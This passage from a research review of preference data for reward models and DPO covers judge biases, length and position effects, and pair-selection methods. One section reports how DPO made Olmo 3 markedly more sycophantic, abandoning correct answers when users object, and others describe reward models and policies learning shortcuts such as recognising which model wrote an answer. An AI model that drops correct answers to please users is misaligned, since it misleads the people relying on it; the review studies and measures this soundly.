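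Agreement is lower on actual preference pairs. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on AI caregivers for people with dementia, had three people compare 400 pairs of dialogues. A judge's label matched the majority's choice 81.3% of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared judges with the majority of three experts on 100 pairs of research plans. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%.

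Those last two figures look almost equal, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance, was 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking and only 0.27 for Gemini. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p-e}{1-e}$$

Solving for *e* gives about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. The experts' verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so Gemini probably leaned more towards the side that the experts usually favoured. A judge can often agree with the experts this way without being good at telling two plans apart. A vote among three judges didn't help either. It matched the experts only 69.2% of the time.

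Disagreement among judges can still be a useful warning. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, three judges labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs with unanimous labels. Four people then checked 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones. They reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. Their consensus matched the judges' label for 24 of 31 kept pairs (77.4%) and 11 of 19 discarded ones (57.9%), but with so few pairs, the difference between these two rates could be chance.

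Dropping pairs with split votes also removes many of the close comparisons that could be valuable for training a reward model.

### Position

Some judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the request. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by asking the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Others have the judge score each answer separately.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, measured the effect of the second remedy on preference data they built for reward models that score answers about images. GPT-5.2 first scored all the answers to a prompt in one request and then scored each answer separately. They kept a pair only if both rounds ranked its answers the same way, which removed about 68,000 of 405,000 pairs, or 17%. A reward model trained on the smaller set picked the better answer in 78.7% of the comparisons in three benchmarks, up from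 76.9%. Position can't explain all the discarded pairs, because a judge's scores also vary between runs.

If developers shuffle the answers, position bias adds wrong labels but can't teach an ordinary reward model to prefer the first answer, because the model scores each answer separately. A generative reward model that compares both answers together can learn the bias, and a careless test can hide it. Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation of one such model, R1-Reward, always put the better answer first, so a model that picked the first answer every time would have got a perfect score.

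### Length

An answer's length, unlike its position, is part of any reward model's input, so the model's scores can pick up a judge's preference for long answers. Geng and colleagues found that replacing their labels based on model size with GPT-4o's labels made the policy's answers about 200 characters longer. They think this is why the policy did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length.

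Labels based on model size can have the same bias. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for judged pairs and 564 for size-labelled ones. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In a fifth of the pairs, then, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one by at least that much. Ettinger and colleagues explain that larger models tend to write more, but whether they do depends on the models. Curci and colleagues measured the difference for several pairings on one set of prompts:

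| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| Many models, labelled by a judge | Many models, labelled by a judge | 55% | 64 |

A reward model could rank 87% of the Gemma pairs correctly by counting characters. The OLMo 2 pairs offer no such shortcut.

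Human labels have this problem too. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO on MultiPref, whose labels come from people, made the answers of a 0.5B policy 96 tokens longer and those of an 8B policy 68 tokens longer. Some of that increase may be an improvement, because longer answers are sometimes better, so correcting for length can go too far. R-DPO, a version of DPO with a length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the increase but left both policies favouring the shorter answer. The judge's ranking of the 8B policies can't show how much of the increase should be removed, because it ranked them in order of length.

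Ettinger and colleagues corrected the data instead of the loss. They filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. They set no limit for reasoning pairs, because longer answers had been useful there. They tried several limits and chose between the resulting policies by comparing benchmark scores and answer lengths and by reading the answers themselves.

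The limit on answer length lowered scores after DPO on mathematics tests such as AIME and MATH, where longer working helps. The released 7B model still improved on MATH, from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO. Staff who tried versions with and without the limit almost always preferred the one with shorter answers.

The disadvantage was temporary. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the limit performed better, and its scores had risen more steadily during training. Ettinger and colleagues suspect this is because the 7B model could use at most 8,000 tokens per answer at that stage, and a policy that needs fewer words can do more within that many tokens. If they are right, the gain might be smaller for a model allowed longer answers.

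### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied an indirect form of this bias, in which a judge favours a model trained on the judge's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers then used SFT to train one copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models judged the students against each other on two chat benchmarks.

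Let *w*₁ be a student's win rate according to the model it learned from and *w*₂ its win rate according to the rival's teacher. For one student, the measure of bias in Li and colleagues' study simplifies to

$$\frac{w_1-w_2}{w_1+w_2}$$

A judge's bias toward students trained on its own outputs can be measured by how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. The result is then averaged over the two students in each match. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its result is 20%. For Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average was 23.6%, so a student won roughly 1.6 times as often when its own teacher judged as when the other teacher did.

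The effect was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama, and both of the large results for Mistral involved Gemini. It also shrank as the judge and teacher became less closely related. The bias was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for a student of GPT-4o, and 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Students trained on another student's answers still benefited by about 20% when the original teacher was the judge.

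Li and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how preference datasets are used, in which GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers for DPO. The bias was lower, at 5.2%, which they attribute to the training method. A simpler reason may be that the policies were trained only on the judges' choices and had no judge-written text to imitate. Even so, a policy trained on one judge's labels will look slightly better than it is if the same judge evaluates it.

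The judges did about as well as guessing when asked to identify a student's answers, so recognition doesn't explain why they favoured their own students. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students did carry traces of their teachers. Having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the bias between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in that test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available.

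The usual precaution is to choose a judge from a different family than the source models. This is hard because many open models were trained on answers from GPT models, and developers often don't disclose this. Another option is to measure the bias on human-labelled pairs and correct for it. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's answer 17.8 points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Adjusting the judge's output with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but giving the judge new instructions didn't help.

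### A trait that no single pair contains

Source models can also pass on behaviour that a careful reader would not find in their answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model became more prone to sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects.

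The study measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Every model tested could answer all of them correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones, averaged over the eleven objections.

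The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the full MMLU test rose slightly during DPO, from 56.3% to 57.5%, so an ordinary knowledge test would not have revealed the problem.

These averages depend a lot on the wording of the objection. After DPO, the model gave in to one objection 92% of the time and never gave in to another. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a particular wrong answer. The model gave in to those 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards. DPO therefore made the model give in to vaguer objections, but it already gave in to specific ones almost every time.

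The preference data contained no explicit examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations of several turns, and only eleven of those had a user correcting a fact. The model didn't wrongly give in in any of the eleven. To check whether the data might reward agreement in general, Blank and colleagues had a judge rate how far each answer endorsed the user's view. Chosen answers did so slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Considered pair by pair, the data should therefore have taught the model not to give in.

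The dataset has two main parts. Training on the judged pairs alone produced a rate of 21.1%, and training on the size-labelled pairs alone produced 38.1%. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the size-labelled pairs, had a rate of 13.6% when tested itself, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers, had a rate of 0.6%.

### Predicting the trait from the source models

Blank and colleagues suspected that the policy had learned the difference between its two source models. They had nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families write new answers to the same prompts and trained 15 more policies, each on pairs from two models of one family. As a predictor, they used the logarithm of the ratio between the sycophancy rates of the chosen answers' model, *s_C*, and the rejected answers' model, *s_R*:

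$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

For the original pairing the ratio is about 22, and its logarithm is 3.1. If both models are equally sycophantic, the predictor is zero, however high their rates are. It explained 76% of the variation in the policies' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). The table shows six of the pairings, all starting from a policy with a rate of 12.5%:

| Chosen answers from (own rate) | Rejected answers from (own rate) | Policy's rate after DPO |
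|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

The first two rows use the same answers with the labels reversed. (The paper's main text gives 35% for the original labels, but its detailed results give 38.1%.) Reversing the labels doesn't solve the problem, because it teaches the policy to write like a 0.6B model. The policy's MMLU accuracy fell to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to name an answer within the length limit. When the user named a wrong answer, the policy still accepted it 81.7% of the time.

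The OLMo 2 rows are the best evidence that sycophancy itself carries over, because the larger model in that family is less sycophantic and the policy followed the smaller, more sycophantic one. The Qwen3 14B and 4B rows are evidence against this. The policy became much more sycophantic when the larger model's answers were the chosen ones, although the larger model was slightly less sycophantic.

Most of the predictor's success comes from the six pairings with Qwen3 0.6B, whose rate is so low that it produces extreme ratios. For the other ten pairings, R² recalculated from the published rates is about 0.2, compared with 0.76 for all sixteen. The predictor therefore works well as a warning when two source models differ greatly, but poorly for ranking pairings that differ by a factor of two or less. Some other difference between large and small models may contribute to the effect.

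The contrast between the two answers matters more than the chosen answers alone. SFT on the same chosen answers raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other methods that learn from both chosen and rejected answers raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Why filtering failed

If a few thousand pairs were responsible, developers could find and remove them. Blank and colleagues tried two methods that had worked for other problems.

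The first method uses activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. It averages how these changed between the SFT and DPO versions of the model on the test questions, which gives a direction for the new behaviour. For every preference pair, it then subtracts the rejected answer's activations from the chosen answer's, and removes the pairs whose difference points most strongly in that direction. Removing 60,000 pairs didn't reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

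For the second method, they instructed the model to yield to social pressure and measured how much this raised the probability of each chosen answer compared with the rejected one. The 25,000 pairs with the largest increases should have been the most harmful. But with Olmo 3's own training settings, a policy trained on them was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, and leaving them out of training didn't help. The method did find harmful pairs in an older collection that mixes UltraFeedback with other datasets.

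Training on random samples of the size-labelled data shows why. The rate rose from 14.3% with 10,000 pairs to 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, which was enough to match the official DPO model. Any trace of the trait in a single pair must be very faint, so filtering can't remove the trait without discarding most of the dataset.

### New answers to old prompts

The same study includes a test that resembles updating an old dataset. DPO on Tülu 3's official preference data, which was labelled by a judge, lowered the 8B policy's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the policy but replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, labelled by model size, the rate rose to 27.0%. The newer answers may not explain the whole increase, because the labelling method changed too.

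A developer who refreshes a dataset may therefore introduce a trait that the old version didn't have, and reading samples of the new pairs won't reveal it. Developers can test the source models beforehand without training anything. If the model that wrote most of the chosen answers shows some unwanted behaviour many times more often than the one that wrote the rejected answers, the policy may well learn it. These tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to look for, so developers also need to compare the policies trained on the old and new versions on more than the usual benchmarks.

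Curci and colleagues point out that differences between two source models may cancel out across a whole dataset but remain within each subject. Suppose the model that wrote the chosen answers uses bullet points in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the model that wrote the rejected answers does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, both models use bullet points in half of their answers. Yet within either subject, someone who knew these rates could use bullet points alone to guess, with 80% accuracy, whether an answer was chosen.

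Blank and colleagues recommend using source models with similar sycophancy rates or, more realistically, a large pool of models with a judge. But a large pool doesn't remove traits that correlate with quality. In their tests, stronger models were often more sycophantic, and a good judge chooses stronger models' answers more often. This would explain why the judged half of Olmo 3's data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.1%.

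### Would a separate reward model learn the trait?

All the models that Blank and colleagues trained were policies. There is a theoretical reason to expect something similar in reward models, since they use the same kind of loss. Suppose model *C* writes every chosen answer and model *R* every rejected one, with probabilities *p_C* and *p_R*. Given answers *a* and *b*, one from each model, the probability that *a* is the chosen one is

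$$\frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)+p_C(b)\,p_R(a)} = \sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)}-\ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

This has the same form as the reward model's prediction, a logistic function of the difference between two scores. The best-fitting score for an answer is therefore the logarithm of *p_C*/*p_R*, which measures how much more likely *C* is than *R* to write that answer. A reward model that fits such data perfectly scores answers by how strongly they suggest *C* rather than *R* as the author, and quality affects the score only where it helps distinguish the two.

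Qwen3 32B is about 22 times as likely as Qwen3 0.6B to give in to a user's objection, so an answer that gives in would score 3.1. The larger model is slightly less likely to stand firm (86.4% against 99.4%), so an answer that stands firm would score −0.1. The reward model would therefore have about a 96% probability of preferring the answer that gives in.

A real reward model might not go that far. The training data contain no such conversations, so it would have to learn the preference from fainter signs of authorship in ordinary answers. Policies evidently do something like this, but they may do it by becoming more like one source model in general. A reward model only produces a score, so it may not learn the preference in the same way.

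Experiments support this indirectly. DPO gives each answer an implicit score, so researchers can measure how often a policy ranks its pairs correctly during training. Curci and colleagues found that policies did so about 27 percentage points more often on size-labelled pairs than on judged ones, even though training on size-labelled pairs improved benchmark results less. The policies had learned an easy way to distinguish the answers that had little to do with quality. In one set of OLMo 2 pairs without a length difference, a classifier using only formatting ranked a chosen mathematics answer above a rejected one 83% of the time.

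In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, a dataset of answers written by a fixed set of models and ranked by people, and another on 50,000 of their own pairs. The MM-RLHF reward model scored 94.7% on a small benchmark from the same project but 51.2% on another benchmark, about the same as guessing. The other reward model scored 77.1% and 75.9%. The researchers suspect that the stronger models' style had become a sign of quality in MM-RLHF, though the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in how they were labelled.

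Their own method largely avoids the problem. For each prompt, they pick one model at random from a pool of six and have it write all the candidate answers. The chosen and rejected answers then come from the same model, so a reward model can't tell them apart by which model wrote them. But one model's answers are often similar in quality. If all of them are bad, a randomly chosen stronger model writes a better one with the help of a reference answer. If all are good, the original model answers again from a distorted version of the image. Developers of text-only data would need another way to produce the worse answer. Using one model for all the answers also doesn't remove the judge's own biases, such as a preference for long answers.

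## ActiveUltraFeedback: the same prompts answered by thirty newer models

Melikidze and colleagues, based mainly at ETH Zurich, have come closest to rebuilding a 2023 preference dataset with later models. They kept UltraFeedback's prompts, had thirty newer models answer them, and trained both reward models and policies on the resulting pairs. The Tülu 3 researchers had also replaced UltraFeedback's answers, but they tested only policies.

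The study aimed to get good preference data from fewer ratings by predicting which two answers to a prompt would be most useful to compare. It wasn't about ageing, but Melikidze and colleagues also trained the same starting model on UltraFeedback's original pairs, so their results give some idea of how much newer answers and a better choice of pairs each add.

### Thirty answers to every prompt

The thirty source models are all open, come from twelve families and date from 2024 and 2025. They range in size from 0.5 billion parameters to 671 billion, for DeepSeek-V3. As in UltraFeedback, each model received a randomly drawn principle with the prompt. Melikidze and colleagues dropped the principle that asked for a confidence percentage, because the judge might mark down answers that expressed doubt.

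The judge was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is also one of the thirty source models, so the dataset has the same risk of self-preference as UltraFeedback had with GPT-4. It scored the four UltraFeedback aspects from 1 to 5, but it saw each answer alone. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, so 70% on "5" and 30% on "4" became 4.7. This removed ties, which affected 14.7% of pairs when they used the digit the judge wrote. Letting the judge reason first made the scores cruder, because for 88% of prompts it then put all its probability on a single digit for every aspect of both answers.

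*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests its judge on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models. Each prompt comes with four answers, usually one of them right, so guessing scores about 25%. The judge scored 74.4% when its ratings were averaged over the possible digits and 69.8% when only the most likely digit was used. An 8B reward model from Skywork's 2025 series scored 83.9%, but in early experiments, policies trained on labels from its scores were much worse than those trained on the judge's labels.

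Writing the answers took about 600 GPU hours, and rating them took another 600. Melikidze and colleagues rated every answer in advance so that they could compare nine ways of choosing pairs. A developer using a method that needs ratings for only two of the thirty answers would spend roughly 40 GPU hours on rating. Writing the answers would then take most of the GPU time, the reverse of what Banerjee and colleagues found. *ActiveUltraFeedback — Combined* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) contains all thirty rated answers to each of 140,000 prompts, so others can already reuse some of this work.

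### Choosing one pair out of 435

Thirty answers can form 435 pairs. To choose a pair without rating every answer, Melikidze and colleagues use a reward model that estimates both scores and uncertainty. A 4B Skywork reward model, which stays fixed, turns each answer into a list of numbers. Twenty small networks with different starting weights each predict a score from that list. The average of their scores is the predicted score *r*, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty *u*. After every 64 prompts, the networks train again on all the verdicts collected so far.

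DeltaUCB, one of the study's two new selection rules, looks for the pair that could plausibly have the widest quality gap. It picks the answers *j* and *k* that maximise

$$\sigma\big((r_j+\beta u_j)-(r_k-\beta u_k)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the reward model's loss and β, set to 1 or 2, controls how much the uncertainty counts. In other words, it takes the answer that might be the best and the answer that might be the worst. Here is a made-up example with β = 1:

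| Answer | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Highest plausible score | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.6 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

A and D have the largest gap in predicted score, but DeltaUCB picks B and C because their gap could be as wide as 4.1 points, while the gap between A and D could be at most 3.5. The judge then rates B and C, and its ratings determine the label even if they contradict the prediction. This gives the networks training data on two answers whose predicted scores were uncertain.

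The other new rule, double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random score for each answer from between its lowest and highest plausible scores and picks the answer with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the answer with the lowest score. The first pick could be A or B and the second C or D, so the dataset gets more variety than it would from a fixed rule.

### Newer answers, same result

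Every reward model and policy in the study started from Tülu 3 8B after SFT. The table shows how much training on each set of pairs added to the starting model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model score is from RewardBench 2, where the starting model scored 0.290. The policy score is the mean of four benchmarks after DPO, and the starting model's mean was 0.506.

| Preference pairs (UltraFeedback prompts) | Reward model | Policy after DPO |
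|---|---|---|
| Original answers and labels | +0.295 | +0.037 |
| New answers, old pairing rule | +0.287 | +0.036 |
| New answers, two at random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| New answers, best of thirty over worst | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| New answers, DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| New answers, DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | +0.100 | +0.137 |

Under the old pairing rule, which pairs the best of four answers with a random one of the other three, answers from models up to two years newer, scored by a newer judge than GPT-4, did no better than the 2023 originals. The average scores differed by 0.008 for reward models and 0.001 for policies, within the noise that Melikidze and colleagues put at 0.02 and 0.008.

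The reward models had different strengths, though. RewardBench 2 has six domains, including Factuality, which tests whether a reward model detects false statements, and Focus, which tests whether it detects that a well-written answer is slightly off topic. In the domain results that Melikidze and colleagues published online, training on the new answers with the old rule raised the score by 0.443 on Factuality and 0.188 on Focus. Training on the original pairs raised it by 0.344 and 0.495, averaged over five training runs.

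Perhaps the models of 2023 misunderstood prompts more often, so UltraFeedback contains more answers that miss the point, which newer models seldom produce. The other selection rules fit this explanation. Two older rules, DTS and MaxMinLCB, tend to pick two excellent answers, and they changed the Focus score by +0.024 and −0.025. DeltaUCB, which is designed to pair a good answer with a bad one, raised it by 0.553.

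### The rejected answer makes the difference

The judge's ratings of the chosen answers averaged 4.75 out of 5 with both DRTS and the old selection rule. Its ratings of the rejected answers averaged 1.97 with DRTS and 3.81 with the old rule. The worse rejected answers raised the gain from DPO from 0.036 to 0.127.

This supports Geng and colleagues' view that the quality gap is what matters. It is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that worse rejected answers helped little on AlpacaEval 2, where the difference here was 19 points. The old rule's average gap was already 0.94, well past the point where Geng and colleagues saw the benefit level off, though that average includes many near-ties.

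DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, the problem of finding the best of several options through comparisons. Among the methods that rate only two answers, they had the best chosen answers, with scores of about 4.86. But the average gap between chosen and rejected answers was under 0.3 points, and both methods produced worse reward models and policies than random pairs did. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that finding the best answer is a different task from finding an informative pair.

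For DPO, the gain from selection held up over five runs with different random seeds. DRTS averaged 0.114 and DeltaUCB 0.101, compared with 0.035 for the original pairs. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 DRTS or DeltaUCB pairs also beat policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen by the old rule or at random. DeltaUCB's whole advantage over the original pairs came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. On grade-school mathematics and precise instruction-following, it added 0.040 and 0.025, almost the same as the 0.039 and 0.025 from the original pairs.

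The advantage for reward models is much less certain. Melikidze and colleagues chose the settings of their selection rules by their scores on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they report. In the five repeated runs, DeltaUCB added 0.282 on average and DRTS 0.277, slightly less than the original pairs' average of 0.298. DeltaUCB's drop from 0.339 is about five times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be chance. The repeated runs may have used the settings tuned for DPO. If so, a developer would have to select separate pairs for reward models and for policies, and the released datasets come in one version for each.

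### What changed besides the age of the answers

Both the judge and the answers changed, so better answers with worse labels could have produced the same averages, or the reverse. The comparison of judges for Tülu 3 makes a large effect from the change of judge unlikely in either direction, at least for DPO. The original pairs came from a cleaned release of UltraFeedback, and the pairs Cui and colleagues first published might have done worse.

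Newer source models aren't necessarily stronger. Nine of the thirty have four billion parameters or fewer, and DRTS barely improved the policy without the small models. The gain was 0.073 with only the fifteen smallest models, 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest, and 0.112 with all thirty. A developer who replaced UltraFeedback's answers with ones from only today's best models would probably get a worse DPO result than the table suggests.

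Melikidze and colleagues applied their selection rules only to the new answers, so the table doesn't show how the 2023 answers would do if the worst of each four became the rejected one. Selecting from the 2023 answers may have given some of the same gain, although four answers per prompt leave less to choose from than thirty.

The gains also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues tried SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for the length of answers. With SimPO, the new answers under the old pairing rule added 0.181, as much as DRTS did. The original pairs seem to have added only 0.095, averaged over five runs, though the paper doesn't name the data for those runs. With IPO, another variant, the new answers added 0.135 and the original pairs apparently added 0.106. Newer answers may therefore have helped more than the DPO results suggest, mostly on AlpacaEval 2.

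These results all depend on one starting model from 2024. The answers in the benchmark, RewardBench 2, also come mostly from 2023 and 2024 models, including Zephyr, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reward model trained on old answers is therefore at little disadvantage there. The same comparison on answers from 2026 might favour the newer pairs.

### Why size-labelled pairs made poor reward models

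Pairing Qwen3 32B's answer as chosen with Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected gave the best policy after DPO but by far the worst reward model. That reward model scored 0.390 on RewardBench 2, a gain of 0.100, while one trained on random pairs scored 0.568. Using more data, the 272,000 prompts of the Tülu 3 dataset, gave a smaller gain of 0.085.

A reward model with a score this low is probably worse for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, starting each time from the same Tülu 3 model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The policies all averaged about 60 when the reward model scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2, was built on a Tülu model, and had trained on prompts like those used in the reinforcement learning. A reward model that scored 42.0 produced a policy that averaged 56.4. On UltraFeedback's prompts, every other reward model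 in Melikidze and colleagues' study scored between 49.8 and 68.5, so the differences between them may matter little for training.

Melikidze and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of variety. Every pair compares the same two models, so the reward model learns from only the kinds of good and bad answers that those two produce. Wrong labels can't explain much of the failure, because the judge rated the 32B model's answers 4.55 on average and the 0.6B model's 2.92, a wider gap than in random pairs.

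But the reward model may instead have learned to recognise the stronger writer, a shortcut that lowers the loss when one model writes every chosen answer. It would then be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when equally capable models wrote them. On Focus, where the right and wrong answers came from the same pool of models, the size-labelled pairs lowered the score by 0.034. They raised the mathematics score by only 0.028, although Qwen models are strong at mathematics and their answers should have been good training material.

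Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, observed something similar in policies. They trained six open models of seven to eight billion parameters on 10,000 prompts about safety. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones, a simple linear classifier could separate them, and the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. Yet these policies gave harmful answers to hostile prompts far more often than policies trained on pairs in which they had written both answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned from differences in style. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general benchmarks, so ordinary tests can miss this kind of shortcut.

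In the domain for precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u", Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so recognising which model wrote an answer should be useless. Yet on Tülu 3's prompts, the size-labelled pairs added 0.164 in this domain, the most of any set of pairs. The domain has only 160 prompts, so some of that gain may be luck, but the reward model had evidently learned more than how to recognise the writer.

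Both explanations could be partly right. To tell them apart, one could add variety by using pairs from many model families, but still always mark the larger model's response as preferred. Melikidze and colleagues didn't try this.

### Bad answers from the better model

A more direct way to stop a reward model from relying on which model wrote an answer is to include pairs in which the stronger model wrote the rejected one. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of such pairs in *OffsetBias*. They had noticed that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in the data used to train judge models, and suspected that these judges had learned to favour GPT-4's habits, such as writing long answers, over correctness.

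NVIDIA's researchers adopted the idea for the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025). Their weaker model was DeepSeek-V3 and their stronger one DeepSeek-V3-0324, an updated version. They built each pair as follows:

1. DeepSeek-V3 rewrites a prompt so that it asks for something slightly different.
2. The stronger model answers the rewritten prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected one for the original prompt.
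3. The weaker model answers the original prompt, and its answer becomes the chosen one.

Suppose a user asks for vegetarian dinners that are rich in iron. The rewritten prompt asks only for dinners rich in iron, and the stronger model writes a polished list that includes beef. The weaker model writes a plainer list of lentil and spinach dishes. A reward model that scores polish ranks this pair wrongly, and training corrects that error. If such pairs are as common as pairs in which the stronger model wins, a reward model that ranks responses by recognising which model wrote them will do no better than chance.

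The NVIDIA researchers first tried asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but this didn't work. The reason may be that reward models detect errors made on request more easily than natural ones, as Malik and colleagues found when they built the Factuality domain. An off-topic answer has no planted errors because it is a genuine attempt to answer a different question.

The finished training set has 82,000 pairs. About 46,000 come from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which leaves roughly 36,000 generated ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that smaller reward models were influenced more by style and less by overall quality than larger ones, so such pairs may be most useful for models of around 8B, the size that Melikidze and colleagues trained. The paper doesn't report how the reward model would have performed without the generated pairs.

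Park and colleagues did measure the effect of their 8,504 pairs. Adding them to an existing reward model's training data raised its RewardBench score from 85.8 to 89.8, and its score on that benchmark's hard chat questions from 65.1 to 80.7. In 3,062 of the pairs, one answer is off-topic but usually better written than the correct one. In the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus made a deliberate error, the method that failed for NVIDIA. It may have worked here because they discarded pairs that two judge models both got right, which removed the obvious errors.

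The off-topic pairs may have a narrow benefit. When Park and colleagues left them out of a judge model's training, its accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on a test that includes questions built by the same method, but by less than half a point on two other tests. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate errors lowered accuracy by three to five points on all three tests. Park and colleagues warn that their data lean in the opposite direction from ordinary preference data and should only supplement it. Their reward model got much better at rejecting long wrong answers, but worse at rejecting answers that sound right because they repeat familiar knowledge.

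### Where the old Skywork pairs still win

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts from version 0.2 of the 2024 Skywork collection, from Skywork and UltraFeedback together, and from Tülu 3's preference data. The table shows the gains on RewardBench 2:

| Prompts from | Original pairs | New answers, old rule | DeltaUCB | Best of thirty over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +0.295 | +0.287 | +0.339 | +0.318 |
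| Skywork | +0.377 | +0.234 | +0.262 | +0.325 |
| Skywork and UltraFeedback | +0.378 | +0.240 | +0.292 | +0.325 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.297 | +0.343 | +0.383 | +0.344 |

On Skywork's prompts, no way of choosing among the new answers did as well as the original pairs, even when the judge rated all thirty. But on Tülu 3's prompts, the new answers beat the original pairs even with the old pairing rule. UltraFeedback is the oldest of the three datasets, yet its gain from new answers was between the other two, so age alone evidently doesn't determine whether replacing a dataset's answers will improve a reward model.

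Melikidze and colleagues find Skywork's lead unsurprising, because its makers selected the pairs for training reward models. Writing new answers discards that work, including the human labels and matched refusals in parts of the collection. It also discards the pairs from Park and colleagues, which make up about 11% of version 0.2. Those pairs are valuable because of how their two answers relate to each other, and thirty models answering the same prompt as well as they can won't reproduce that relationship.

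The off-topic pairs may also inflate the Skywork data's score on this benchmark, because Malik and colleagues built the Focus domain in much the same way, by rewriting prompts. In their experiments with the same Tülu 3 model, a reward model trained on Skywork's data scored 93.7% on Focus, compared with 71.3% for one trained on Tülu 3's data. On Factuality, the model trained on Skywork's data scored lower, at 62.9% compared with 74.3%.

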